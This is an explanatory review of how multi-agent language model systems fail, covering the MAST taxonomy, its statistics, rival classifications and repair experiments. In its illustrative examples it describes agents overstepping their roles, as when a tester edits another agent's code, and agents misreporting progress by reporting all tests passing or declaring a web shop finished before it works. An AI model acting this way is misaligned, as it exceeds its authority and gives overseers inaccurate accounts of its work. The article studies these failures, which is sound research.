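# Organizational failures in multi-agent language model systems

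## What multi-agent language model systems are and what can go wrong in them

A multi-agent language model system is a group of two or more AI agents that exchange messages or share files while working on one task. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which can write prose, program code and commands to other software. Developers build these systems to write software, search the web and automate office work. The systems can fail in some of the same ways as human offices. For example, two agents may do the same job, or a decision may not get passed on. Researchers disagree about what causes these failures and how closely the systems resemble human organizations.

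### Agents, orchestrators and traces

A language model alone only produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when the software around it supplies a prompt that sets out the task, a record of what has happened so far, and tools that carry out the actions its text specifies, such as searching the web or running code. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in nearly these terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a shorter definition in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), describing agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

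Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out. At step t the agent has a history h(t), which starts with the task description. The model reads the history and picks an action a(t), usually a call to a tool. The environment returns an observation o(t), and the software adds both to the end of the history:

h(t+1) = h(t) + [a(t), o(t)]

The model chooses each action using only the history, which has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. When the history outgrows the window, the software cuts some of it. An agent can therefore lose an instruction from the start of the run without making any reasoning error. Anthropic's engineers guard against this by having their main agent save its plan in separate storage.

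An agent differs from an ordinary automated process in that the model is free to choose the next step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "workflow" only for a chain of model calls whose order a programmer fixed in advance. The distinction is not sharp, since some systems fix the order of the stages but leave the agents free within each one.

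An orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. A worker usually sees little beyond its own part of the task, so it has to guess anything the orchestrator leaves out of the assignment. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its part.

A trace is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and result. The traces that Cemri and colleagues collected average more than 15,000 lines. Traces are the main evidence of how a group failed, because the final output seldom shows it. In one trace from their collection, a supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in to an app and gives it an e-mail address as the username. The phone agent opens the app's documentation, which specifies a phone number, but tries the e-mail address anyway. It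 gets an error and reports that the credentials are wrong. Anyone reading only that report would suspect the password, but the trace shows that the documentation specified a phone number and that the phone agent never passed this on.

### Why people split a task, and how

In a hypothetical task, a customer wants a small web shop that sells candles. Buyers must be able to order without an account, every price must include tax, and the shop must never sell a candle that is out of stock. One capable agent could attempt the whole task, but there are several reasons to use more than one.

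The most obvious benefit of using several agents is speed, since two agents can build the catalogue and the checkout at the same time. Each agent also has its own context window, so one that works only on the checkout can fill its window with the payment company's documentation without pushing out anything about the catalogue. Agents can specialize through different prompts, tools or models. They can also check each other's work. A tester reads the code without the long history that led the coder to write it that way, so it may notice problems that the coder's own review misses. Some groups of agents form with less planning. Reid and colleagues describe companies whose departments each automate their own work, until an agent that handles new hires has to deal with the agents that grant computer access and set up pay.

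Splitting work among agents has a drawback that Kim and colleagues call the "coordination tax". A single agent keeps everything in one history, but agents in a group have to compress what they have learned into messages, which loses some information. How much is lost, and where, depends on how the group is organized.

In the simplest design, a single agent does everything. Kim and colleagues still count this as a single-agent system if the agent reviews its own work, because all the reasoning happens in one loop.

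Independent agents work without contact with each other, and a final step combines their outputs. For the candle shop, three agents might each build a complete shop, and the final step would choose one. Combining outputs can involve a vote or a comparison, but in the version that Kim and colleagues built, the final step joins the outputs together without comparing them.

In an orchestrator-worker system, one agent plans and the others carry out parts of the plan. Anthropic's research tool works this way: a lead agent splits up a question, creates several search agents that run in parallel, reads their results and decides whether to create more. Designers also choose how long a worker lasts. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* contrasts workers that end after one bounded job with "teammates" that take successive jobs from a shared queue and keep what they have learned. A long-lived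 coding agent would remember a decision made an hour earlier about the shop's database, while a new one would know about it only if its assignment included it.

In a discussion among equals, no agent is in charge, and the agents read one another's contributions over several rounds until they agree or reach the round limit. Kim and colleagues also define a hybrid, in which an orchestrator's workers can talk to each other directly.

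The last arrangement is a fixed pipeline of roles, best known from simulated software companies. *ChatDev* (2023) takes a project through design, coding and testing, and breaks each phase into subtasks. Two agents in different roles handle each subtask, one as instructor and one as assistant. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) follows the "waterfall" model of software engineering, which has stages for requirements, design, implementation and testing, with formal documents passed between them.

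The arrangements differ in who can send messages to whom and in how fast the total work grows. In the table, k is the number of steps one agent may take, n the number of agents, r the number of rounds in which an orchestrator hands out work, and d the number of rounds of discussion. The first four growth rates come from Kim and colleagues, leaving out the small amount of extra work needed to combine results. The pipeline's growth rate is the sum of the work in its stages.

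| Arrangement | Who sends messages to whom | Where the final result is settled | Model calls grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No messages | In the agent's own loop | k |
| Independent agents | Each agent to the pooling step | In the pooling step | n × k |
| Orchestrator with workers | Orchestrator to each worker and back | With the orchestrator | r × n × k |
| Equal agents in discussion | Every agent to every other | By agreement among the agents | d × n × k |
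| Fixed pipeline of roles | Each stage to the next | In the last stage | the sum of the steps in all stages |

Kim and colleagues distinguish message passing from coordination, which means steering who does what. A group can exchange many messages and still coordinate very little.

### Five failures in one web shop

Suppose the customer's request goes to a manager (the orchestrator), two coders and a tester. One coder builds the storefront, with the catalogue and the shopping cart, and the other builds the checkout. Words such as "manager" and "disagreement" come from human workplaces, and here they describe only what the agents write and do. Reid and colleagues use "planning" with the same caution, to mean that the model produces output we would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

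The tester finds that the checkout rejects postcodes with a space in them. Its job is to report the fault, but it edits the checkout code instead, runs its tests again and reports that everything passes. This is *role confusion*, in which an agent does another agent's job or acts beyond the authority its role gives it. The repair may well be correct, but only the tester has checked it, and the checkout coder, whose history still holds the old version, may overwrite it with its next change. Agents easily step outside their roles when those roles consist of a few sentences in a prompt. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints a role prompt from ChatDev that begins "You are Chief Executive Officer" and then lists duties. If the candle shop's tester has a prompt like this and a tool for editing files, only the prompt's wording keeps it from editing the checkout code.

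The customer wanted buyers to be able to order without an account. The manager's assignment to the checkout coder includes "a simple form for customer details". The coder builds a form with a name, an address and a password, and describes it to the tester as the registration page. The tester confirms that registration works. This is *goal drift between agents*, in which the goal or its constraints change or disappear as work passes from one agent to another. Each message is a fair summary of the one before it, but buyers now need an account to order. The waterfall pipeline's tester would probably have caught this fault because it derives its test cases directly from the user's requirement.

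Next the coders disagree about how long the shop should reserve a candle for a buyer who has started to pay. The checkout coder has read the payment company's documentation and proposes 30 minutes, because some payments take that long to clear. The storefront coder proposes 10, so that candles go back on sale quickly. The manager splits the difference and picks 20. A payment that clears after 25 minutes now pays for a candle that the shop may have sold to somebody else. This is a *badly settled disagreement*, one that ends for reasons unrelated to which side had the better grounds. A group can also settle a disagreement badly by giving in to the agent that repeats itself most, or by dropping the question and letting each coder build its own version.

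Both the cart and the checkout need to show a total with tax, but neither coder has been assigned that calculation, so both write it. This is *redundant work*, in which agents repeat a step that the group has already taken, or do the same job twice, with no benefit. (Independent agents duplicate each other's work on purpose, so their repetition doesn't count.) The wasted computing is often less harmful than inconsistencies between the duplicates. Suppose a candle costs €2.22 before a 20% tax. If the cart rounds the taxed price of each candle and the checkout rounds only the sum, a buyer of three sees €7.98 in the cart and €7.99 at the checkout.

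As the run gets longer, the tester reports that the catalogue loads slowly, and the storefront coder stores ready-made copies of the pages. The copies go out of date and show sold-out candles as available. The tester reports this, and the coder removes the copies, which makes the catalogue slow again. After several such rounds, reports about the catalogue fill the manager's history. When the latest one is marked as solved, the manager declares the shop finished, although nobody has connected the cart to the checkout. This is *loss of task coherence*, in which the group no longer keeps track of the whole task and its competing requirements, so the parts stop fitting together or the agents keep reworking one of them. Unlike goal drift, it can happen even when every message repeats the customer's conditions word for word.

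Real cases are harder to classify. If the finished shop requires a password, the manager may have left the condition out, the coder may have ignored it, or the software may have cut it from the coder's history. Cemri and colleagues stress that different causes can produce the same surface behavior, and that people can tell them apart only by reading the trace.

### What makes a failure organizational

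If the checkout coder misspells a command and the program crashes, the fault is the coder's own, and a single agent could have made the same mistake. In the five failures above, by contrast, most steps look reasonable given what the agent had seen at the time. A manager should keep assignments short, and a coder that needs a total should write one. The failures arose because a message left something out or because no agent had been given a necessary job.

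Reid and colleagues point out that a system made up of safe agents is not necessarily safe. In one of their invented examples, an agent that runs a city's power grid reports after a blackout that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of danger but still too fragile for a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand brings the substation down again. An inspector who examined either agent alone might find nothing to correct. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checks on each component cannot replace a check on the whole system.

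Organizational failures are not always easy to separate from individual errors. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. The misreading is an individual error, but the failure of three more agents to question it is organizational, so a count of failures will depend on which of the two the person counting records.

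There are three main explanations for these failures. The first is bad organization. Cemri and colleagues, whose Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is the best-known classification, argue that many failures come from the design of roles, handovers and checks, and that better models alone will not remove them. The second is that the agents run on weak models, which misread, forget and guess where a stronger model, perhaps working alone, would not. The third comes from the behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963. In their account, firms are coalitions of members with limited rationality and partly conflicting goals, so some such failures would appear in any organization, however well designed and however able its members. Few researchers who study these systems set out to test that theory, so applying it to their findings means interpreting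 the evidence after the fact.

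## How researchers have classified and counted the failures

Choosing between the three explanations requires knowing which failures happen and how often. Cemri and colleagues tried to find out with MAST, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Its percentages, which people often quote as evidence about causes, are weaker evidence than they look, partly because of how the team collected and labeled the runs.

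### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

Cemri and colleagues built their list of failures from 150 traces, gathered from five frameworks, the software packages in which such systems run. MetaGPT and ChatDev simulate software companies, HyperAgent repairs existing code, AG2 has agents solve math problems in conversation, and AppWorld provides mock versions of everyday apps for agents to operate. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the traces. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from their material instead of testing a hypothesis on it. A reader notes whatever goes wrong, compares it with earlier cases, and keeps regrouping the notes until further traces contain no new kind of failure.

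Categories based on one team's reading may not make sense to others, so three annotators refined them over three rounds. In each round, they independently labeled five traces, compared their results, and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions that had caused disagreement. The discussions alone took about ten hours, and the list shrank from 18 failure modes to 14.

They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement is misleading here because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Two people who nearly always answer "absent" will usually agree, even if neither has looked at a trace. Kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e for the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of labels at random. Then

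κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but they had just spent hours settling what the definitions meant.

Reading more than 1,600 traces by hand would have been slow and expensive, so the team used OpenAI's o1 model instead. They gave it each trace with the definitions and a few labeled examples, and tested it on human-labeled traces they had set aside. o1 agreed with the experts in 94% of cases. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83% of the failures it reported. These figures imply that a given mode was present in only about 16% of cases, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right 84% of the time. Chance agreement is roughly 74%, and (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) gives the kappa of 0.77 that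 the team reports. Without the examples, kappa was only 0.58.

Human annotators also applied the finished definitions to two frameworks that had not been used to develop them, OpenManus and Magentic-One, and reached a kappa of 0.79. The model o1 then labeled 1,642 traces from all seven frameworks, and the published percentages were calculated from its labels. Three experts each labeled the same 21 traces by hand.

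### The fourteen failure modes

The definitions in the table shorten those of Cemri and colleagues.

| Mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | | 44.2% |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | Agents break a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its role, sometimes into another agent's | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps without need | 15.7% |
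| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and an agent returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on because they do not recognize that they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | | 32.3% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over for no good reason | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information instead of asking | 6.8% |
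| 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something that others need | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its own reasoning calls for | 13.2% |
| Task verification | | 23.5% |
| 3.1 Premature termination | Agents stop before they have finished or exchanged what they need | 6.2% |
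| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | Agents check, but fail to validate the result properly | 9.1% |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the labels assigned. Because a run can carry several labels, the 15.7% for step repetition does not mean that agents repeated steps in 15.7% of runs.

The failed phone login from AppWorld shows how the labeling works. The supervisor in that trace has the user's passwords and contact details. The phone agent has the app's documentation and instructions to ask the supervisor when something is unclear. The phone agent found the username format in the documentation but never passed it on, so the label is 2.4, information withholding. The supervisor also never asked why the login kept failing, which fits 2.2. If the software had cut the documentation from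 the phone agent's history before the agent wrote its report, the same omission would have been labeled 1.4. Cemri and colleagues give cases like this as their reason for defining such narrow modes.

Other labels are applied to errors that have little to do with working in a group. In one AG2 run, the task is to find how much John spent at the market. The assistant agent correctly gets $4,500, but then calculates how much money he has left and submits that amount, $5,500, as the answer. The run is labeled with task derailment and missing verification.

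Some of the five failures in the candle shop fit MAST better than others. The tester who edits the checkout code clearly fits mode 1.2. The order form that demands a password could go under 1.1 or 2.3. Step repetition covers agents that redo finished work, but it doesn't really cover two coders who write the same tax calculation at the same time. No mode covers the manager's compromise of 20 minutes, since nobody withheld information and the manager considered both coders' input.

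*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) encounters the same gap. It classifies three of its own cases by MAST, but the one in which the agents anchored on a midpoint matches no single mode cleanly. The paper chooses mode 2.4 as the closest and describes it as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, whereas Cemri and colleagues define it as withholding information. Counts from different teams are hard to add up if the teams define the same mode differently.

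### What the shares depend on

Three different sets of category shares have been published. The figures in the table come from the latest version of the paper, which covers 1,642 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and describes the sample as more than 200 traces from seven frameworks, which suggests an earlier version. A third set, 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%, appears to come from the first version, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes as covering 150 tasks in five frameworks. The sets differ because the samples do, so comparing them doesn't show whether agents' behavior changed between versions.

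Most of the current sample (1,357 of 1,642 traces) comes from AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev, and each framework has a different mix of failures. When both used GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Including more MetaGPT runs would therefore have raised the overall share of verification failures.

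The models matter at least as much. GPT-4o accounts for 721 of the runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 323. The rest used GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much smaller CodeLlama-7b. Each open model was used for 200 runs, in the same two frameworks and on the same tasks. o1 marked loss of conversation history 69 times in CodeLlama's runs and once in Qwen's, so a good part of the 2.8% for that mode may come from a single weak model. All of these models are old by October 2026, so the shares best describe how systems failed in 2024 and early 2025.

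The labels also don't separate failed runs from successful ones. Cemri and colleagues found failure modes in both, though more of them in the failed runs. In ChatDev, step repetition appeared in 20% of both successful and failed runs. In MetaGPT, agents broke the task specification more often in successful runs (33.3%) than in failed ones (16.7%). The team calls modes 1.5 and 2.4 more "fatal" because they appeared almost only in failed runs. However, the percentages are consistent with about 30 runs of each system, so the evidence for calling a mode fatal is only one or two runs per system.

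### MAST on newer models

Repeating MAST's count on stronger models would be valuable, but one study that appears to do so may only reproduce the original figures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose faults in computer systems from alerts and logs. It lists MAST's 14 failure modes with prevalence rates "across our trajectories". The category shares of 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% match MAST's, and so do all 14 individual shares, apart from rounding.

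Jha and colleagues almost certainly reprinted the original figures, so their paper is not a replication. Two separate samples would not agree to a tenth of a percentage point on 14 numbers, especially with different models and tasks. Their agents also worked alone, so it is hard to see how 1.9% of the failures could have consisted of ignoring another agent's input. They nevertheless use the shares to argue that their own design removes more than two thirds of the observed failures.

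The same paper has other counts that do look new, from the more recent models Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition was again common, with 36 cases for Gemini and 86 for GPT-OSS, but it was a poor indicator of failure because it appeared in well over half of both Gemini's successful runs and its failed ones. Incorrect verification was a much better indicator. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini, and in 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS.

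*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* covers 310 runs with these three models on ITBench, the benchmark that Jha and colleagues used. It reports 2.6 failure modes per run for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-OSS. The study is a useful extension, but Cemri, Pan and Stoica, who helped create MAST, took part in it, so it is not an independent test. No one seems to have published a count of MAST's failure modes in multi-agent runs on the strongest models of 2026.

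The ITBench results show that most of MAST's failure modes can occur in a system with a single agent. Only two, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, clearly require a second agent, and together they account for less than 3% of the labels. The other modes may still arise from how agents work together, but the label alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

### The claim that 79% of failures are not the models' fault

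People often read MAST as showing that about 79% of failures come from specification and coordination, not from the models. SoftwareSeni's *Why Forty Percent of Multi-Agent AI Projects Fail*, a company blog post, is typical in attributing nearly 79% of problems to these two causes, "not technical implementation". It also attributes about 16% to infrastructure problems, but MAST has no category for these.

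The 79% is the sum of two category shares from the earlier sample, 41.8% and 36.9%. The same two categories add up to 76.5% in the latest version and 68.6% in what appears to be the first. The remaining 21% in the earlier sample are verification failures. A bigger problem is that MAST has no category for model errors, so their share could not be measured, however common they were. Cemri and colleagues accept that some failures stem from the limits of current models, but say they focused on patterns that better design might reduce.

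They say an agent may disobey its task or role because of the design of the roles and workflow, a poor prompt from the user, or the limits of the model. They argue that better message formats will often not be enough to fix misalignment between agents, because the agents fail to work out what other agents need to know, and developers may have to train models to do this. They therefore attribute misalignment, the second of the two categories in the 79%, partly to the model.

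Their data allow a rough test of whether the labels in the first two categories record only design and coordination. If they do, the counts should stay about the same when the model changes but the framework and tasks don't. In the 400 runs with open models, o1 assigned 347 such labels to Qwen and 1,083 to CodeLlama. Stronger models also differ. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the team also raised success rates by changing prompts and workflows while keeping the same model, so design matters too. A label such as "disobey task specification" therefore describes a failure that either the model or the design could have caused.

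In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues went through about 10,000 runs and sorted the failures by the ability that the agent lacked. This scheme makes every failure look like a shortcoming of the agent, much as MAST's first category makes failures look like faults of design. Researchers need experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed to find out which view is right, because neither set of totals can show this.

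### Risks, bug reports and debates

Reid and colleagues wrote their report at the Gradient Institute, with support from the Australian government, for organizations that are about to use such systems. They describe six failure modes but do not count how often they occur. In a *cascading reliability failure*, one agent's error spreads because others build on it, as with the misread sales forecast. *Communication failures* include misread messages, lost information and conversations that repeat without making progress. *Deficient theory of mind* means an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, is aiming for or will do.

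The other three have no real counterpart in MAST. *Monoculture collapse* occurs when agents that run on similar models all fail on the same input. If the candle shop's coder and tester use the same model, the tester may overlook the kind of fault the coder tends to make. *Conformity bias* means that agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, which is nearly the opposite of MAST's ignored input. *Mixed motive dynamics* arise when each agent pursues its own sensible objective and the system as a whole does worse, even though one organization controls all the agents.

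The gap is partly due to method. An annotator who reads one trace at a time can see that a tester missed a fault, but would need to compare many runs to find that the coder and tester keep missing the same faults. The two schemes also treat causes differently. Cemri and colleagues use the lack of a theory of mind to explain coordination failures, while Reid and colleagues list it as a failure in its own right.

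Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the problems developers report on GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source software. They collected 22,848 closed "issues", which are fault reports and requests for changes, from 21 well-known projects, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2. They used a model, DeepSeek-R1, to select the issues that concerned multi-agent systems, then checked its selection by hand. This left 944 issues, which they classified by the first problem each one mentioned.

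The largest group, at 22.0%, concerns orchestration and execution. Its most frequent complaints are that agents fail to coordinate or hand over tasks (62 reports) and that steps run in the wrong order (40). Memory and shared state come next at 14.7%. Requests for new features make up 13.2%, and problems with how developers implemented a system make up 10.6%. Role issues account for 3.8% and model issues for 1.6%.

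Rehman and colleagues take the pattern to mean that most problems come from weak coordination and few from the limits of individual agents. This interpretation calls for caution because people use a project's issue page to report problems its maintainers can fix, and the maintainers of a framework can't fix the model. Many of the reports also describe ordinary software bugs. For example, one developer found that a component meant to run several agents in sequence ran only the first. The effect on the task would look like a breakdown in coordination, even though no language model made a bad decision.

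The filtering adds some uncertainty. On a test sample of 500 issues, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human coders on 452, but much of that agreement could be expected by chance because most of the issues were irrelevant. The published totals imply that it missed 20 of the 102 relevant issues and let in 28 irrelevant ones, for a kappa of about 0.71. In the full collection, the researchers seem to have reviewed only the issues the model selected, so any relevant ones it missed were left out. They also kept only 4% of the full collection, although the coders had judged a fifth of the test sample relevant.

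A fourth count covers groups of equal agents that discuss a question over several rounds. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with open models. They built their taxonomy from the 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the sorting. As a check, the team asked people who had not yet seen the categories to describe what went wrong in 200 of the discussions, and 93.4% of the errors these people named fitted one of the detailed labels.

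Pitre and colleagues also labeled 500 discussions that ended correctly, without telling the annotating model how they ended. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed discussions. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of successful discussions and 94% of failed ones, and a persistent wrong framing of the question appeared in 8% and 60%, respectively. They conclude that the difference lies in whether agents recover from mistakes. This is partly circular, since a group that ends on a wrong answer has by definition not recovered. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative. They agree with what Cemri and colleagues found for step repetition in ChatDev, that the errors people notice first may be poor predictors of whether a run succeeds.

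The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so they cannot go side by side as if they measured one thing.

| Source | What it covers | How many | What a percentage refers to | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Runs of seven frameworks, successful or not | 1,642 | All labels assigned | System design, 44.2% |
| Reid and colleagues | Ways in which a system could fail | 6 | No percentages | None |
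| Rehman and colleagues | Issues that developers reported and closed | 944 | Issues, one problem each | Orchestration and execution, 22.0% |
| Pitre and colleagues | Discussions that ended in a wrong answer | 3,211 | Discussions that contain the error | Recovery and correction, 94.9% |

New schemes keep appearing. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions one by Greyling (2026) that groups failures by the software layer where an engineer should fix them. It also cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from systems in use, including runaway loops and exhausted budgets. Engineers may well find Greyling's scheme more useful than MAST, but the two serve different purposes.

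### Finding the responsible agent and step

All of these schemes classify failures by type. A developer with a long trace also needs to identify which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this task failure attribution. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset for this purpose, and Cemri and colleagues describe it as linking each failure to a specific agent and step.

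An obvious test is whether the run would have succeeded if one step had been different. The phone login probably would have succeeded if the phone agent had reported that the app needed a phone number, if the supervisor had supplied the number at the start, or if the supervisor had asked what the documentation required. Three steps by two agents pass the test. One could blame the earliest step, the supervisor's, but the supervisor was the one agent that had not seen the documentation.

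Longer runs are harder to classify because errors lead to more errors. Pitre and colleagues compared each discussion with others of similar length at the same round. After a group had agreed too early, its agents were 2.8 times as likely as the baseline to ignore a tool's result and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction. Early agreement also followed ignored evidence. The researchers therefore allowed several labels for each discussion and did not look for one decisive mistake.

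Automated methods have not solved the problem. In October 2026, Pitre and colleagues still cite Zhang and colleagues for the point that the responsible agent or the decisive step can be hard to locate even after a system has failed. *DCFA* (2026), one of the newest methods, borrows ideas from causal analysis and identifies a gap in research on why these systems leave their intended path.

Pitre and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on 304 discussions to predict when a particular error would appear in the next round. The model uses only the pattern of the answers, such as how often agents disagree or change their minds, not the text of the messages. The researchers report that its warnings catch nearly all cases of persistent wrong framing and premature agreement before the group gives its final answer. The usefulness of these warnings depends on the number of false alarms,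 since a model that always gave a warning would also catch every case. The model could help a developer decide when to step in, but it would not identify the agent that started the problem.

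## The view that bad organization causes the failures

Looking for the agent and step responsible for a failure makes sense only if some agent did something wrong. On the organizational view, a group can fail even if every agent handles its own part well, because of how its designers divided the work, the information and the authority. Cemri and colleagues, the best-known supporters of this view, conjecture that better models alone will not be enough to prevent such failures. They reason that organizations of capable people sometimes fail catastrophically because of a bad structure, and they expect the same of capable agents.

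*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites this passage but drops the word "conjecture". It says the study "finds" the claim to be true, and uses it to justify adding redundancy instead of improving the individual agents. Cemri and colleagues could not have found this, because it is a prediction about models that did not exist when they collected their traces.

### Why better models might not be enough

The best argument for the conjecture is that a capable agent still can't use information it doesn't have. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that work in parallel on a company's finances. One assumes that the fiscal year ends in December and the other assumes March. Neither can see the other's work, and the orchestrator receives conflicting figures without the assumptions behind them. A more capable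 agent could still make a conflicting assumption, since nothing in its history shows what the other agent assumed.

A better model could still help by improving the organization itself. A more capable orchestrator might specify the fiscal year in both assignments, and a more capable worker might state its assumption in its report. In a human firm, the people whose skill is in question usually don't design the structure, but in these systems the orchestrator is itself a language model and does part of the organizing.

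Cemri and colleagues support the claim about people by citing research on industrial accidents and on organizations that avoid them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argues that we should expect accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways the operators can't foresee and where one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Even competent operators can't prevent all such accidents. Karlene Roberts (1989) and Gene Rochlin (1996) wrote about high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents.

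In the organizations this research describes, checks overlap, so a second person can catch what the first missed. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Even a junior member of an aircraft carrier's deck crew can stop a landing. Members also train constantly and report their own mistakes.

A developer can easily copy some of these practices in a multi-agent system, for example by adding a second tester or letting any agent halt the run. But the research only partly supports the conjecture. Perrow doubted that extra safeguards always make a system safer, because they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. High-reliability organizations also select and train their members carefully, so their success with a good structure doesn't show that structure can make up for a lack of skill.

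### Repairing ChatDev without changing the model

Cemri and colleagues tested the effect of structure more directly by repairing ChatDev, the simulated software company, while keeping the same model. They used ProgramDev, a set of 32 requests for small programs. The original ChatDev succeeded on 25.0% of them.

The first repair was a change to the role prompts, which their paper describes in one place as giving the CEO agent the final say and in another as improving the role specifications. The team had seen the chief product officer agent end discussions with the CEO before they had dealt with all the requirements, so the new prompts allowed only the senior agent to close a conversation. In the same prompts, the team also instructed the checking agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task. After these changes, the success rate rose to 34.4%.

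ChatDev normally goes through its phases once. With the second repair, the agents kept revising the program until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had dealt with the reviewers' objections, or until they reached a limit on the number of rounds. The success rate rose to 40.6%.

The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points are both measured from the original 25.0%, so they should not be added together. The three success rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 of 32 tasks, and differences this small could be due to chance. If a repair had no real effect, each task whose result changed might be equally likely to get better or worse. Under that assumption, even if no task got worse, chance would produce a split as one-sided as three to none about one time in four, and five to none about one time in 16.

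The baseline is also uncertain. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues put ChatDev's success on ProgramDev at 33.3%. Different tasks or runs may explain why the two baselines differ, but the gap is almost as large as the gain from the first repair. The second repair also added rounds of revision, which use more computing, and a single agent with more chances to revise its program might have improved too.

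The comparison between ChatDev and MetaGPT is another kind of evidence that structure matters. MetaGPT works like an assembly line, with standard procedures for each role, while ChatDev relies on dialogues between agents and has separate phases for review and testing. MetaGPT had fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but more verification failures, which is roughly what one would expect if standard procedures prevent misunderstandings and separate reviews catch faults. Structure may affect the final result much less than it affects the mix of failures, since the April 2025 version gives success rates of 40.0% for MetaGPT and 33.3% for ChatDev.

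A full organizational explanation would also let developers predict which failures a new design will have. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that developers can't use MAST to predict these failures from a description of their system. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a review of qualitative research methods, similarly classifies MAST as describing patterns without explaining them.

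### Changing who is accountable

Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated the organization of a group from the procedure that combines its members' answers. They borrowed a management scheme that marks each person as responsible for doing a task, accountable for the result, consulted or informed. In the main experiment, they kept the roles, models and procedure fixed and moved the "accountable" label between two agents, a chair and a critic, or removed it. They tested each setting on ten questions and ran everything three times.

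Two of the procedures, voting and debate, don't use the label, so any differences between the three versions had to be due to chance. On school math problems, the averages over three runs differed by at most 4 percentage points, but the gap between the best and worst version within a single run averaged 17 points. That gap indicates how much noise to expect with ten questions.

A third procedure, LLM-Blender, does use the label, because the accountable agent merges the other agents' answers into the final one. Moving the label from the chair to the critic therefore moved the merging from the model GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek-V4. Chen and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. The average rose from 0.34 to 0.42 in one set of runs and from 0.34 to 0.48 in another,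 and the critic's version scored highest every time. For comparison, they used Mixture-of-Agents, in which the same agent combines the answers wherever the label is, and the ranking of its three versions changed from run to run.

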